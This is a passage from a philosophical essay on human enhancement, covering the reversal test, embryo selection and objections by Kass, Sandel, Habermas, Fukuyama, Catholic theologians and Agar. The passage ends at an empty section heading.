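Selection raises another difficulty, because parents who choose one embryo over another are deciding which child will exist, not improving anybody's life. Progress Educational Trust, in a review of Harris's book, cites the philosopher Rebecca Bennett, who argues that even a severely disabled child is likely to have a life worth living. If so, the parents have not harmed that child by failing to select a healthier one. They then have little reason to select for the child's own sake on a person-affecting view, which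 counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. They still have a reason to select on an impersonal view, which also counts the value of lives that depend on the choice. A safe gene therapy for someone already alive avoids this problem, so the argument for enhancing existing people is stronger.

Harris's and Savulescu's arguments don't depend on people becoming posthuman. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández class both men as advocates of enhancement rather than transhumanists. In their account, advocates of enhancement want particular benefits and might be content with a lifespan of 200 years, while a transhumanist would generally prefer 1,000.

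### The reversal test

Some critics expect bad results from enhancement even if it is medically safe. Smarter people might get bored sooner, for example, or invent more dangerous weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that many of these critics have status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the current one.

Bostrom and Ord test for bias against enhancement by asking about the opposite change. If it would be bad to raise everybody's intelligence, would it be good to lower it? Almost everyone will say no. A critic who thinks that both changes would make things worse must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction does harm. But average intelligence could lie anywhere in a wide range, and only a few points in that range can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present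 level were one of them. Unless the critic can explain why the present level is best, we therefore have reason to suspect bias.

The bias occurs elsewhere. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had a reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and only 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one. The groups may have had somewhat different needs, but this is unlikely to explain why so few customers in either group preferred the other's service.

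Michael Sandel is a critic who can pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, because he seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, and so does not treat the present amount as ideal. The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a weaker position. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it worried about much longer lives and even considered whether the same reasoning meant we should shorten the ones we have. It rejected that idea but, as Bostrom and Ord complain, never explained why a longer maximum lifespan and a shorter one would both be worse.

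### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of their reversal test, the double reversal test, partly to answer the objection that the present level of intelligence isn't ideal but the burdens of changing it would be too great.

Imagine a chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and it will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal while the therapy keeps working, so everybody will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Should we add more of the chemical to the water to keep intelligence where it is?

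That would be absurd. Yet leaving the water alone gives us the same result that the therapy would have given us if the water had always been clean. It is hard to see why that result would be good after a poisoning but bad without one.

The example works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if we do nothing. Doing nothing usually keeps intelligence at its present level, so a critic of enhancement can defend both. When the poison fades, doing nothing raises intelligence, so the critic has to choose between doing nothing and keeping intelligence at its present level.

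The test deals well with transition costs. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, and some games would become too easy. But people would face the same costs when the poison faded, and nobody would add poison to avoid them. The test does not favour every enhancement, however. If everyone grew four inches taller, we would have to replace clothes, vehicles and doorways for no obvious benefit, so someone who had used growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height might sensibly stop when the danger passed.

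Other critics say that intelligence benefits people mainly by putting them ahead of others. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there. Some of the value of being clever does come from being cleverer than others, and that part would vanish if everyone gained equally. But if all of the value came from this, lowering everyone's intelligence equally would do no harm. Hardly anyone believes that, since a less intelligent population would presumably find fewer cures for disease.

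Inequality is a partial exception. Bostrom and Ord imagine that only the rich could afford the enhancement, and ask whether it would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. They expect most people to say no. But they admit that this argument fails for a person of average welfare, because making that person either better or worse off makes society less equal. An egalitarian can therefore explain why the person's present level is best for equality.

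The test is less effective against fears about risk. Bostrom and Ord point out that surprises can be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, and doubt that its members could have foreseen literature or music. They add that cleverer people might be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. But the test can only answer worries about what cleverer people would do with their intelligence, not worries about the treatment, because the story of the water supply assumes that the therapy is safe. In real life, the years of poisoned water would also have tested the therapy on the whole population, so the people who let the poison fade would know far more about the therapy's side effects than people deciding whether to start using it.

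The reversal test is also a much weaker argument for becoming posthuman than for modest enhancement, which it supports well. Bostrom and Ord note that a large change is more likely to overshoot an optimum, so rejecting both a large increase and a large decrease is less suspicious. They suggest repeating the story, with one poisoning after another and a new therapy each time, until people are far more intelligent than anyone is today. At which stage should we have stopped? A critic need not name the stage in advance, because the question can be asked again after each gain and the answer may change. Clarke (2016) thinks the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way for critics to meet its burden of proof.

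### Why have we not already evolved to be better?

If natural selection has already optimized a trait, it is no coincidence that the trait's current value is the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence. Whether the objection works seems to depend on the trait, and *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a method for judging each case.

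In "The Wisdom of Nature", Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg concede to opponents of enhancement that the human body is far more complex than anything engineers have designed, and that doctors often do harm even when they only try to repair it. So before we accept a proposed improvement, they say, we should ask why we have not already evolved it. One good answer is that conditions have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Another is that evolution could not have produced the trait, just as no animal can grow a titanium skeleton. A third is that the trait is good for us but bad for reproduction, as contraception is.

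One possible enhancement is a treatment that slightly prolongs the growth of a baby's brain. The brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60 percent. For most of human history food was often scarce, so a child whose brain needed more energy could have starved. Slower maturation was also dangerous, and a larger head might not have fitted through the birth canal. In rich countries today food is plentiful, childhood is much safer and surgeons can perform caesareans. The old dangers explain why our ancestors did not evolve longer brain growth, but they give us no reason to reject it now.

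Bostrom and Sandberg would approve of such a treatment, but only in a limited sense. Their argument removes one general reason for pessimism, but doctors would still have to test the treatment. People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on tests of mental ability, but this does not show that a baby whose brain grew for longer would become cleverer.

They are more cautious about drugs such as modafinil, which help people stay awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand its other functions, so nobody can say what we would lose by sleeping less. If saving energy were its only function, we could safely sleep less now that food is plentiful. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, mention a warning from animal research, in which mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive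 to pain.

The method's weakness is that anyone can invent a plausible story about life on the savannah, and few of these stories are easy to check. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to clinical trials, which seems right, since it is more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding what is safe.

### What has arrived

Harris wrote around 2007 that techniques were becoming available to extend life expectancy "from tens to hundreds of years", but no such technique has arrived. Bostrom was more careful, writing in 2005 that we were still far from being able to halt or reverse ageing.

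Harris also mentioned drugs that improve concentration and memory, which exist but have small effects. In trials on healthy adults, methylphenidate (Ritalin) raises scores on mental tests by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and modafinil by less. A fifth of a standard deviation would be three points on an IQ scale, and the effect wears off with the dose. Bostrom and colleagues describe stimulants as trading more relaxed and wandering thought for sustained focus. That may suit someone with a long report to finish, but it is not a general increase in intelligence.

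Appetite has turned out to be a better target. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues argued that people might benefit from a lower set point for hunger and fat storage, because our ancestors needed reserves against famine and we mostly do not. They noted that efforts to lower it had so far had limited success. In the same year American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss, after a trial in which patients lost about 15 percent of their body weight. The drug had been in development long before, so their argument was not a bold forecast, but the result fits their reasoning. Most patients take semaglutide as therapy, though its use by a person of normal weight to feel less hungry is closer to enhancement.

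Couples having IVF can now act on Savulescu's principle. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, that offer polygenic embryo selection. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The companies score each embryo, and the parents decide which one to implant.

How much parents can expect to gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of twenty 1.87, so doubling the number adds only about a fifth to the gain. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern calculated from 2016 and 2017 data that choosing the best of ten would add about 3 IQ points, with an upper limit of about 9 for this kind of score. The critical essay *Science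 fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* includes a later simulation in which the gain is 6 points, or about ten months of schooling if parents select for education instead.

The essay compares those 6 points with the 8 points by which one person's scores differ, on average, between two IQ tests taken a month apart. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real gain of 6 points would still show in an average over many people, where differences between tests largely cancel out. But a couple could not tell from their own child whether the selection had worked.

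Martschenko and Trejo report that Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has said people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A gain of 6 IQ points could have an effect of that size, because small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. If everyone gained 6 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would more than triple, from about 0.13 percent to 0.47 percent, though nearly all children would still score below 145.

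Critics also dispute how well the scores predict anything. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis's magazine, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 percent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Among unrelated people, the score partly reflects differences between the homes they grew up in, whereas siblings share a home. Parents selecting an embryo are choosing between siblings, so the 5 percent figure is the relevant one for them. The magazine also cites a 2021 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found no statistically significant difference in expected education between embryos selected for it and embryos chosen at random from the same parents.

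*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. In the article's own test of the company's score on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest had a predicted gain of 1.66 years. Many couples get far fewer than twenty embryos from a cycle of IVF. All these gains are predictions, and the oldest children whose parents used such scores are still in primary school.

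## The case that human nature should not be redesigned

Leon Kass, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas would object to parents using embryo selection to get a more intelligent child even if it worked as well as its sellers hope, harmed nobody and cost almost nothing. Francis Fukuyama would even then object to where it might lead. All four argue in secular terms, but their reasons differ, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Kass trusts people's revulsion, Sandel defends the idea that life is a gift, Habermas fears for the child's freedom, and Fukuyama fears for equal rights.

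### Revulsion as evidence

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) took people's revulsion at human cloning as evidence that it was wrong, even though most of them could not explain their reaction. Kass, who trained as a doctor and biochemist, wrote the essay, his best known, after the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, made the news in 1997. Dolly was the only live lamb produced from 277 transfers of adult cell nuclei into eggs, and Kass did not expect many people to try cloning children soon.

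Kass argues that people trust their horror at incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or at eating human flesh, even though nobody can give an argument that matches it. He calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it" (quoted in Econlib 2009). Because people feel something similar about cloning a child, Kass concludes that they have good reason to think it wrong, and that anyone who wants to do it must show that the feeling is only prejudice.

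But many white Americans once felt the same horror at interracial marriage, and could explain it no better. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* (2025) summarises another objection, that disgust evolved to protect us from quite different dangers and is a poor basis for public policy. Kass can reply that only some repugnance is wise, but then he needs a way to tell which, and any test he chooses will be an ordinary reason. We can give good reasons against incest, for instance, such as a father's power over his daughter, and the horror adds little to them.

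Haldane had argued that revulsion shows only that an invention is new, because it fades as people get used to it. Kass agrees that it fades, but takes this as a sign that we have become coarse. He quotes Dostoevsky's line that man gets used to everything, "the beast!", and complains that films and jokes have made us more accepting. But nothing could count against this view, because Kass can call disgust wisdom if it lasts and blame our coarseness if it fades.

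IVF is a fair test of Kass's forecasts. In 1972 he argued that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues followed some of these families for years and found the parents at least as warm and involved as others. This suggests that parents can love a child conceived through IVF as much as any other. But most of these parents did not select their children's traits, so the evidence does not settle what effect selection would have.

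Kass had reasons besides disgust. An outline of the essay in Pecorino (2002), *Reproduction*, lists three: cloning would distort the clone's sense of being an individual, turn procreation into manufacture, and encourage parents to think of children as property. Kass expected the slogan "every child a wanted child" to lead parents to fully accept only the children who fulfil their wants. These are claims about families that we could check, and their merit doesn't depend on anyone feeling disgust.

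In 2001 President Bush announced that Kass would head a new President's Council on Bioethics (Kass and Callahan 2001, editor's note). The council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) is calmer than the essay. In it, the council's members asked what we lose when a drug replaces practice. A runner who trains can see how her effort made her faster, while a runner who takes a drug only finds that she is faster. This argument explains rather well why many people dislike doping in sport, but it is less persuasive where we care mainly about the result. If a surgeon takes a drug to steady her hands, her patient will mostly be glad that they are steady. The argument is also hard to apply to embryos, because nobody gets their initial genes through their own effort.

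Kass predicted that mastery over human nature would inevitably produce people without deep loves or longings, and that the conqueror of nature would become "a contented cow". Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) calls this prediction unsupported, and Kass does not explain why every use of the technology should end the same way. Kass also asked us to respect the special gift of our own nature. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts include malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes a capacity for torture and genocide. So the fact that a trait is natural does not show that it is worth keeping. Kass can still defend particular traits, such as the capacity to long for something, but he has to show what is good about each.

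### Life as a gift

Sandel objects to genetic enhancement without relying on disgust. He starts from the idea that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and that we live better if we remember this. He thinks enhancement comes from a drive to master what we should partly accept, and that it would wear away our sense that life is a gift. For parents, he says in a passage quoted by the blog Times and Seasons, this sense means accepting children "as they come, not as objects of our design". In an extract from his 2004 essay *The Case Against Perfection* that Macmillan reproduces, he argues that humility, responsibility and solidarity depend on this sense.

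Sandel calls parenthood "a school for humility" because parents care deeply about their children but cannot choose the kind they want. If they could, he argues, responsibility would grow out of proportion. He suggests that a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. He adds that many parents of children with Down syndrome already feel blamed by other people.

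Sandel begins his argument about solidarity with insurance. People share the cost of illness partly because none of them knows who will fall ill. If they could learn this exactly from genetic tests, the healthy would leave the scheme and the sick would have to pay for themselves. Similarly, successful people have a reason to share their wealth if they know their talents came from luck. Sandel expects them to feel less obligation once they can regard those talents as achievements.

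The American philosopher Frances Kamm replied in *Human Enhancement*, a 2009 Oxford collection. Most people who seek enhancement, she argues, want its benefits, such as health or a better memory, and want mastery only as a means to them. A bad motive also need not make an act wrong, since a surgeon who operates for glory still saves the patient. Kamm also separates loving a child from choosing one, because before a child exists there is nobody to accept or reject. People look for certain qualities in a partner and then love the particular person they find, and parents could likewise seek certain qualities in a child and then love the particular child they have.

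Sandel can answer that attitudes spread, so parents who have paid for a gifted child may find it harder to love a child who prefers football to the violin. That is possible, but it depends on how far they think they have determined the child's traits. Allen Buchanan, another American philosopher, objects in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that wanting to improve something is different from wanting to control everything. Parents who use embryo selection, for example, still have nearly everything to learn about their child, because genetic scores predict differences between siblings so poorly.

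The argument about solidarity also has a gap. A woman whose parents selected her as an embryo did nothing to earn her talents, so to her they are still a gift, though now from her parents. An adult who enhances himself could more plausibly feel self-made, but people already feel self-made without biotechnology. Sandel's *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), which Theos (2020) describes as returning to arguments from his work on enhancement, is largely a complaint that successful people already think they deserve everything they have. Enhancement might make this attitude worse, but a ban would leave most of it in place.

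His point about responsibility holds up better against these replies. Once a test is cheap and common, people start to ask why someone did not take it, and parents who would rather not choose become answerable for not choosing. That doesn't settle whether the test should be forbidden. Vaccines also make parents answerable, and most of us think they are worth that burden, but a few points of IQ seem much less worth it.

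Kamm rejects Sandel's argument but has her own worry about parents choosing their children's traits. She suspects that most people can think of only a few good ways to be, so parents would choose the same predictable traits. Chance has produced kinds of excellence that nobody would have thought to choose.

### The child as somebody's project

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose death at the age of 96 Moulson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in March, set out his argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). It goes roughly like this:

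1. To live as a free person, you must be able to see your life as your own work and yourself as the equal of everyone else.
2. If your parents chose your traits to suit a plan of theirs, you will find their intention in your own body, where you cannot argue with it.
3. They designed you and you can never design them, so the relation between you is permanently one-sided.

Habermas concludes that liberal societies should not permit genetic enhancement. He would allow therapy for grave diseases, because we can safely assume the future person would agree to it.

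Bostrom replies that a person whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as she would have had if chance had picked them, and more if the change gave her wider abilities. He thinks she is mistaken if she believes she has no choice. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that genes determine a life, but Habermas's objection doesn't depend on that view. He is concerned that parents who paid for a child with musical talent presumably expect her to use it, an expectation that doesn't come with genes picked by chance. He also claims only that "we cannot rule out" the damage, and such a modest prediction is a rather weak basis for a ban.

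Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology, feared "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do, so they can make themselves less intelligent or die sooner if they prefer. That may hold for people born centuries from now, but the first designed children would be much less able to undo their parents' choices. Someone whose parents arranged for him to be two metres tall cannot become short, and nobody knows how to undo the effects of a gene on a brain that has already grown.

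Ambitious parents already shape their children without genetic technology. The Hungarian teacher László Polgár decided before his daughters were born that he would raise geniuses. He taught them at home, with hours of chess a day from early childhood. The youngest, Judit, became a grandmaster at 15 and later reached the world's top ten. Suppose another couple chose an embryo with an unusual aptitude for chess, told their daughter about it, and then did not push her to play. She would not obviously be less the author of her life than Judit.

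Habermas would distinguish genetic design from upbringing because upbringing works through communication. A child can answer her parents back, and as an adult she can examine what they did and reject it, but she cannot argue with a gene. A four-year-old cannot really answer back either, though. Early training also has permanent effects, since people who start music late rarely acquire perfect pitch, and a child trained in chess cannot recover the hours she spent on it. A girl whose genes were chosen to make her good at chess can still ignore the game and take up the trumpet.

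Habermas could accept all this and also condemn the training. His objection would then apply to any parents who impose a narrow plan on a child, whether through genes or training. It would have much less force against a change that helps with almost any plan, such as a stronger immune system or a better memory, as long as her parents did not demand that she use it in a particular way. This version of the objection seems to me too narrow for Habermas's purposes, though it would still rule out much of what pushy parents might want.

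Habermas's claim about equality is weaker. Every child depends on parents who chose to have her and gave her a name, a language and often a religion, and she can never do the same for them. Habermas answers that this dependence ends when children grow up, while a genetic design is permanent. But the design gives the parents no further power over their daughter. Once they have died or lost interest, they no longer control her, and as an adult she has the same right to vote as they had.

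Psychologists could test his forecast about self-understanding. Since 2000, some couples have selected an embryo partly so that the child could donate cells to a sick brother or sister. These children were more clearly born to serve someone else's purpose than any child selected for IQ. The oldest are now adults, but there is still no large study of how they see themselves.

### Equal rights and the human essence

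When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea most threatened the welfare of humanity, Fukuyama (2004) answered with *Transhumanism*. He observed that the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal at a time when women and black people did not count, and that societies learned slowly and painfully to give rights to everyone who is human. He argued that they could do so because people believe in a human essence that matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence, and that transhumanists want to modify that essence.

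Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, breaks the argument into three assumptions:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only those who have it possess intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. The enhancements that transhumanists want would remove it.

If all three assumptions were true, enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. Bostrom doubts the first but concentrates on the other two. If a visitor from another planet were as conscious as we are and as able to tell right from wrong, we would surely not deny her any moral standing because she was not human. So the second assumption fails, unless "essence" means something as broad as the capacity for moral agency. In that case the third fails, because a longer life or a better memory does not take that capacity away.

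I think this succeeds against the argument as Bostrom states it. Fukuyama's more political version, however, assumes only that people must *believe* in a shared essence to treat each other as equals. Enhanced people might wrongly stop believing in it. Bostrom points out in his paper on dignity that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who are not white, and that nobody else lost status by this. But the supposed differences in ability were mostly invented, which helped the case for including those groups. The differences between posthumans and the rest of us would be real, so the precedent is less comforting than he suggests.

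Buchanan offers a better reason for hope, arguing that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what people owe each other has full moral status, and a cleverer person does not have more of it. Democracies already apply this principle by giving professors and people who left school at fifteen an equal vote. Someone might still ask whether there is a second, higher threshold that we are too limited to notice. Nobody has said what it would be, but posthumans might claim to have found it, and that claim would be enough to justify Fukuyama's worry.

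Some of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "dignity". Bostrom distinguishes moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from worthiness or excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, which is what he means by posthuman dignity. A critic who calls future people shallow or degraded is questioning their excellence, not their rights, since people are not denied the vote today for being shallow.

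Fukuyama also argues that changing human nature is risky because our good traits are bound up with our bad ones. People who were never violent could not defend themselves, he says, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so we could never predict what changing one trait would do to the rest. The jealousy example is not convincing, since most parents love their children without it. Buchanan disputes the general claim, arguing that organisms consist partly of separate modules that can change without upsetting the whole, since otherwise evolution could hardly have improved anything.

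Still, traits do have unexpected connections. Semaglutide, a drug used to reduce appetite and weight, also reduced craving for alcohol in a small trial published in 2025. That supports Fukuyama's claim that one change brings others, but this side effect was welcome and doctors found it through a trial. His "never" is too strong, although a change to an embryo would be much harder to test and could not be stopped the way a prescription can.

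Fukuyama expected people to accept one attractive enhancement after another without ever converting to transhumanism. He thought this would start with the drugs that Americans already gave their children to change their behaviour. As some people moved ahead, others would feel pressure to keep up, and citizens of poor countries would have no choice in the matter. Bostrom agreed that discrimination and unequal access were real dangers, and wanted governments to make enhancement widely affordable. George Annas and his colleagues went further and predicted slavery or war between humans and posthumans.

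### The Catholic argument in 2026

Sandel is often asked how there can be a gift without a giver. Catholic theologians answer that the giver is God, and in 2026 they applied this answer to transhumanism in two documents. The first, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, appeared in March with the unanimous approval of the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. In May Pope Leo XIV followed with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a formal letter of papal teaching and carries much more authority than a commission document.

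The Commission defines transhumanism much as its advocates do, citing Bostrom, and distinguishes it from critical posthumanism. The theologians call the transhumanist search for immortality naive and arrogant, and describe posthumanism as a form of escapism that begins by devaluing the human. But they do not reject technology. They welcome early diagnosis and better medicine, and warn against both resigning ourselves to all the limits of life and denying that we have any. They write that wanting to go beyond oneself is part of human nature.

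The theologians think transhumanists want something real, but object to how they pursue it. Christians hope for divinisation, a share in God's own life that God gives freely, which the theologians call "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification". They trace the idea to the early Church and find it in Dante, who coined the verb *transumanar* in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human.

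That part of the argument depends on faith. Someone who thinks death is the end has no better alternative to a longer life. The claims that an immortal soul gives the body its form and that only God can decide who is born and who dies also depend on faith. Even for a believer, the argument rules out expecting technology to bring salvation but does not clearly rule out enhancement. A Christian could live for three hundred years, thank God for each year and still hope for the resurrection.

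Much of the commission's remaining argument does not depend on religious faith. It expects transhumanist ideas to lead people to treat the body as something they own and remodel, and to dislike the one they have. It also expects a division between a superior humanity and an outdated one, and asks who would decide who belongs to which. It expects families to plan genetically perfect offspring instead of welcoming children. The theologians add that hospitals and schools exist because people have needs in common, and that transhumanists have trouble saying what would hold a society together once those needs diverged. This is close to Sandel's argument about insurance.

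On disability, the commission argues that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that a life with a disability can contain wisdom and beauty. Many disabled people would agree. But this does not show that we should decline to prevent a disability, and the theologians do not say we should. They write that God does not directly will congenital disabilities as such. They have difficulty saying how far we may go in improving ourselves. They answer that we must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", which gives little help to a Catholic doctor deciding whether she may prescribe a drug that slows ageing.

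The theologians treat AI as part of the same subject. They fear hidden biases in the narrow systems already used to decide who gets a loan, medical care or early release from prison. They expect AGI to replace all the computational and operational parts of human intelligence, and they describe it as still far off and dependent on quantum processors, although AI companies have made their recent advances on conventional chips. They also report the fear that people will ask AI to manage the problems AI has caused, until nobody can reverse the process. Their more philosophical objection is that AI's knowledge would be disembodied and lack both ties to other people and a moral sense. They argue that transhumanists misunderstand their own intelligence because they take this kind of knowledge as the model for it.

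Leo chose his papal name partly because of AI, and compared its arrival to an earlier industrial revolution. According to the National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, the section on transhumanism and posthumanism is one of the keys to his encyclical. Readers who share none of his theology can still follow much of his argument because, as the newspaper's commentator notes, Leo begins from a natural humanism and describes humanity's task in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity, which are not specifically Christian.

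His argument there relies heavily on examples. At the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical, Cardinal Fernández (2026) listed some of the people Leo names, including Marie Curie, Dorothy Day, Maximilian Kolbe, and the parents, nurses and volunteers whom Leo calls martyrs of everyday life. Leo concludes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". Kolbe, a Polish friar, took the place of a condemned man at Auschwitz, which he could not have done if he had been unable to die. So some of the best things people do seem to require being able to suffer and lose.

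That is true, but it is a poor reason to keep the suffering, just as admiring firefighters is a poor reason not to install sprinklers. The examples show that people with ordinary limits can be magnificent, which Bostrom would not deny, but not whether people with fewer limits could be magnificent too. Leo's argument against replacing humanity is stronger. Fernández observes that some forms of posthumanism even suggest that something else should take humanity's place. Bostrom would not accept that either, so the pope and the best-known philosopher of transhumanism agree on this point.

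## Enhanced and unenhanced people in one society

If radical enhancement ever works, it may reach only part of humanity. Some scholars expect the enhanced and the unenhanced to become strangers to each other, and others expect the enhanced to rule the rest. The ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry more about unenhanced people, who already have weapons that could end civilisation.

### Agar's species-relativism

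Nicholas Agar initially defended enhancement with few reservations, arguing in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that parents should be free to enhance their children as long as this enriched the child's plans in life. He opposed radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010), and in a 2014 book he explained how much enhancement he would accept. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) quotes Agar's definition of moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement takes them far beyond that. Agar's examples of the present limits are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. A gene therapy that let people sprint as fast as Bolt would therefore be moderate, but cheetah speed would be radical.

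Agar objects that what is valuable for a being depends partly on its species, a view he calls species-relativism. Dogs get pleasures from smell that we will never have, but we do not feel that we ought to want them. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review: Nicholas Agar's Humanity's End*, adds that few humans greatly enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. Posthumans might likewise be right to value their own lives without giving us any reason to want such lives. We have to choose with the values we have now, and Agar thinks those favour staying roughly as we are.

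Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, summarises what Agar thinks we would lose from enhancement. A woman who became radically enhanced might find her earlier life so dull that she stopped caring about it and let the memories fade, and in that sense her old self would have died. Unenhanced people would lose something too. We enjoy watching athletes partly because we can imagine doing what they do, and scientists want to understand answers as well as have them. Posthuman science might be more accurate, but ordinary scientists would have to take it on trust.

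Bostrom answered an earlier version of this in one of the letters in Hughes and Bostrom (2007), *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. He repeats his argument that some posthuman goods are already values of ours, using health as the example, and does not ask us to defer to posthumans about what is valuable. Agar himself approves of someone who reaches old age without cancer. Bostrom says that avoiding cancer remains desirable after seventy, and that life expectancy would be about a thousand years if nobody died of disease.

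This reply is good for health but weaker for intelligence, because someone can want a healthy body at 600 without wanting to be so intelligent that her friends bore her. But Agar needs members of one species to share their values, and they don't on this subject. About as many philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey would choose immortality as would refuse it. Species-relativism gives those who would refuse a good reason to do so but no reason to stop anyone else, so Agar also has to show that radically enhanced people would harm the others.

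### Fourteen small steps

Agar's definition depends on what is "currently" possible, which can change. Suppose people now live to 80 and each generation lives a fifth longer than the one before. No single increase is very large, but after fourteen of them people live for about a thousand years.

Brennan calls this route weak transhumanism. Its rules forbid any treatment that would take someone far beyond their own starting point. Children would receive many of the accumulated improvements before birth or in their first years, when they had little identity to lose. Each generation would review the results so far and decide whether to continue. If the only available step were a large one, such as mind uploading, people should not take it.

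The lack of a sharp boundary is not by itself a strong objection to Agar, because a life of a thousand years is clearly radical even if nobody can say exactly where radical enhancement begins. Brennan argues more convincingly that much of the harm Agar fears comes from the speed of the change. If the change takes fourteen generations, no single person becomes estranged from her own past.

But if enhancement proceeds in small steps, each generation would judge the next step by values that earlier steps had changed, so we could not infer from its approval that we would approve. Brennan concedes that the people at the end might care no more about our culture than we care about that of *Homo erectus*, but he thinks we can accept this loss as part of making humanity better.

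Small steps also keep a society together only if nearly everyone takes them. Some people would refuse, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and after fourteen generations their neighbours would live twelve times as long as they would. Brennan would let such people catch up in a single leap if they wished. Because the leap might end the person they had been, he would first require an assessment like those some countries require before assisted dying. Those who still refused would live in the mixed society that Agar fears, though nobody had intended to create it.

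### A treaty against a new species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi, three health lawyers in the United States, drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species in 2002. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), they predict that cloning will inevitably lead to attempts to make better children. If these attempts succeed, they expect a new species or subspecies to emerge, whose members will probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans may foresee this and kill the new group first. Because either group could commit genocide against the other, the lawyers call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

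The treaty that Annas and colleagues propose would require countries to prohibit starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one deliberately given a heritable genetic change. The ban would shift the burden of proof to those who want to alter the species, because they would first have to get the law changed. Annas and colleagues think only a body representing everyone on the planet should make that decision.

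Their prediction skips several steps. The ban would cover an embryo whose doctors had corrected the gene for Huntington's disease, and the resulting child would not be alien. Two populations become separate species when they stop having children together, and a few edited genes would not cause that. The treaty would not cover embryo selection, drugs or brain implants, although these could also divide a society. The fear of a pre-emptive massacre is an odd reason for a ban, since we do not normally forbid a minority to have children because the majority might murder them. The fear of slavery is more serious, because people have enslaved each other throughout history with much smaller advantages than posthumans would have.

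Governments never adopted the convention. The United Nations discussed a narrower treaty against human cloning, but its members voted 80 to 79 on 6 November 2003 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

National laws have gone further. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose rules require restraint, 29 of which have ratified a binding European convention. China had only non-binding guidelines when the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, mainly for taking reckless risks with the girls' health, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

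### Higher status or only greater power

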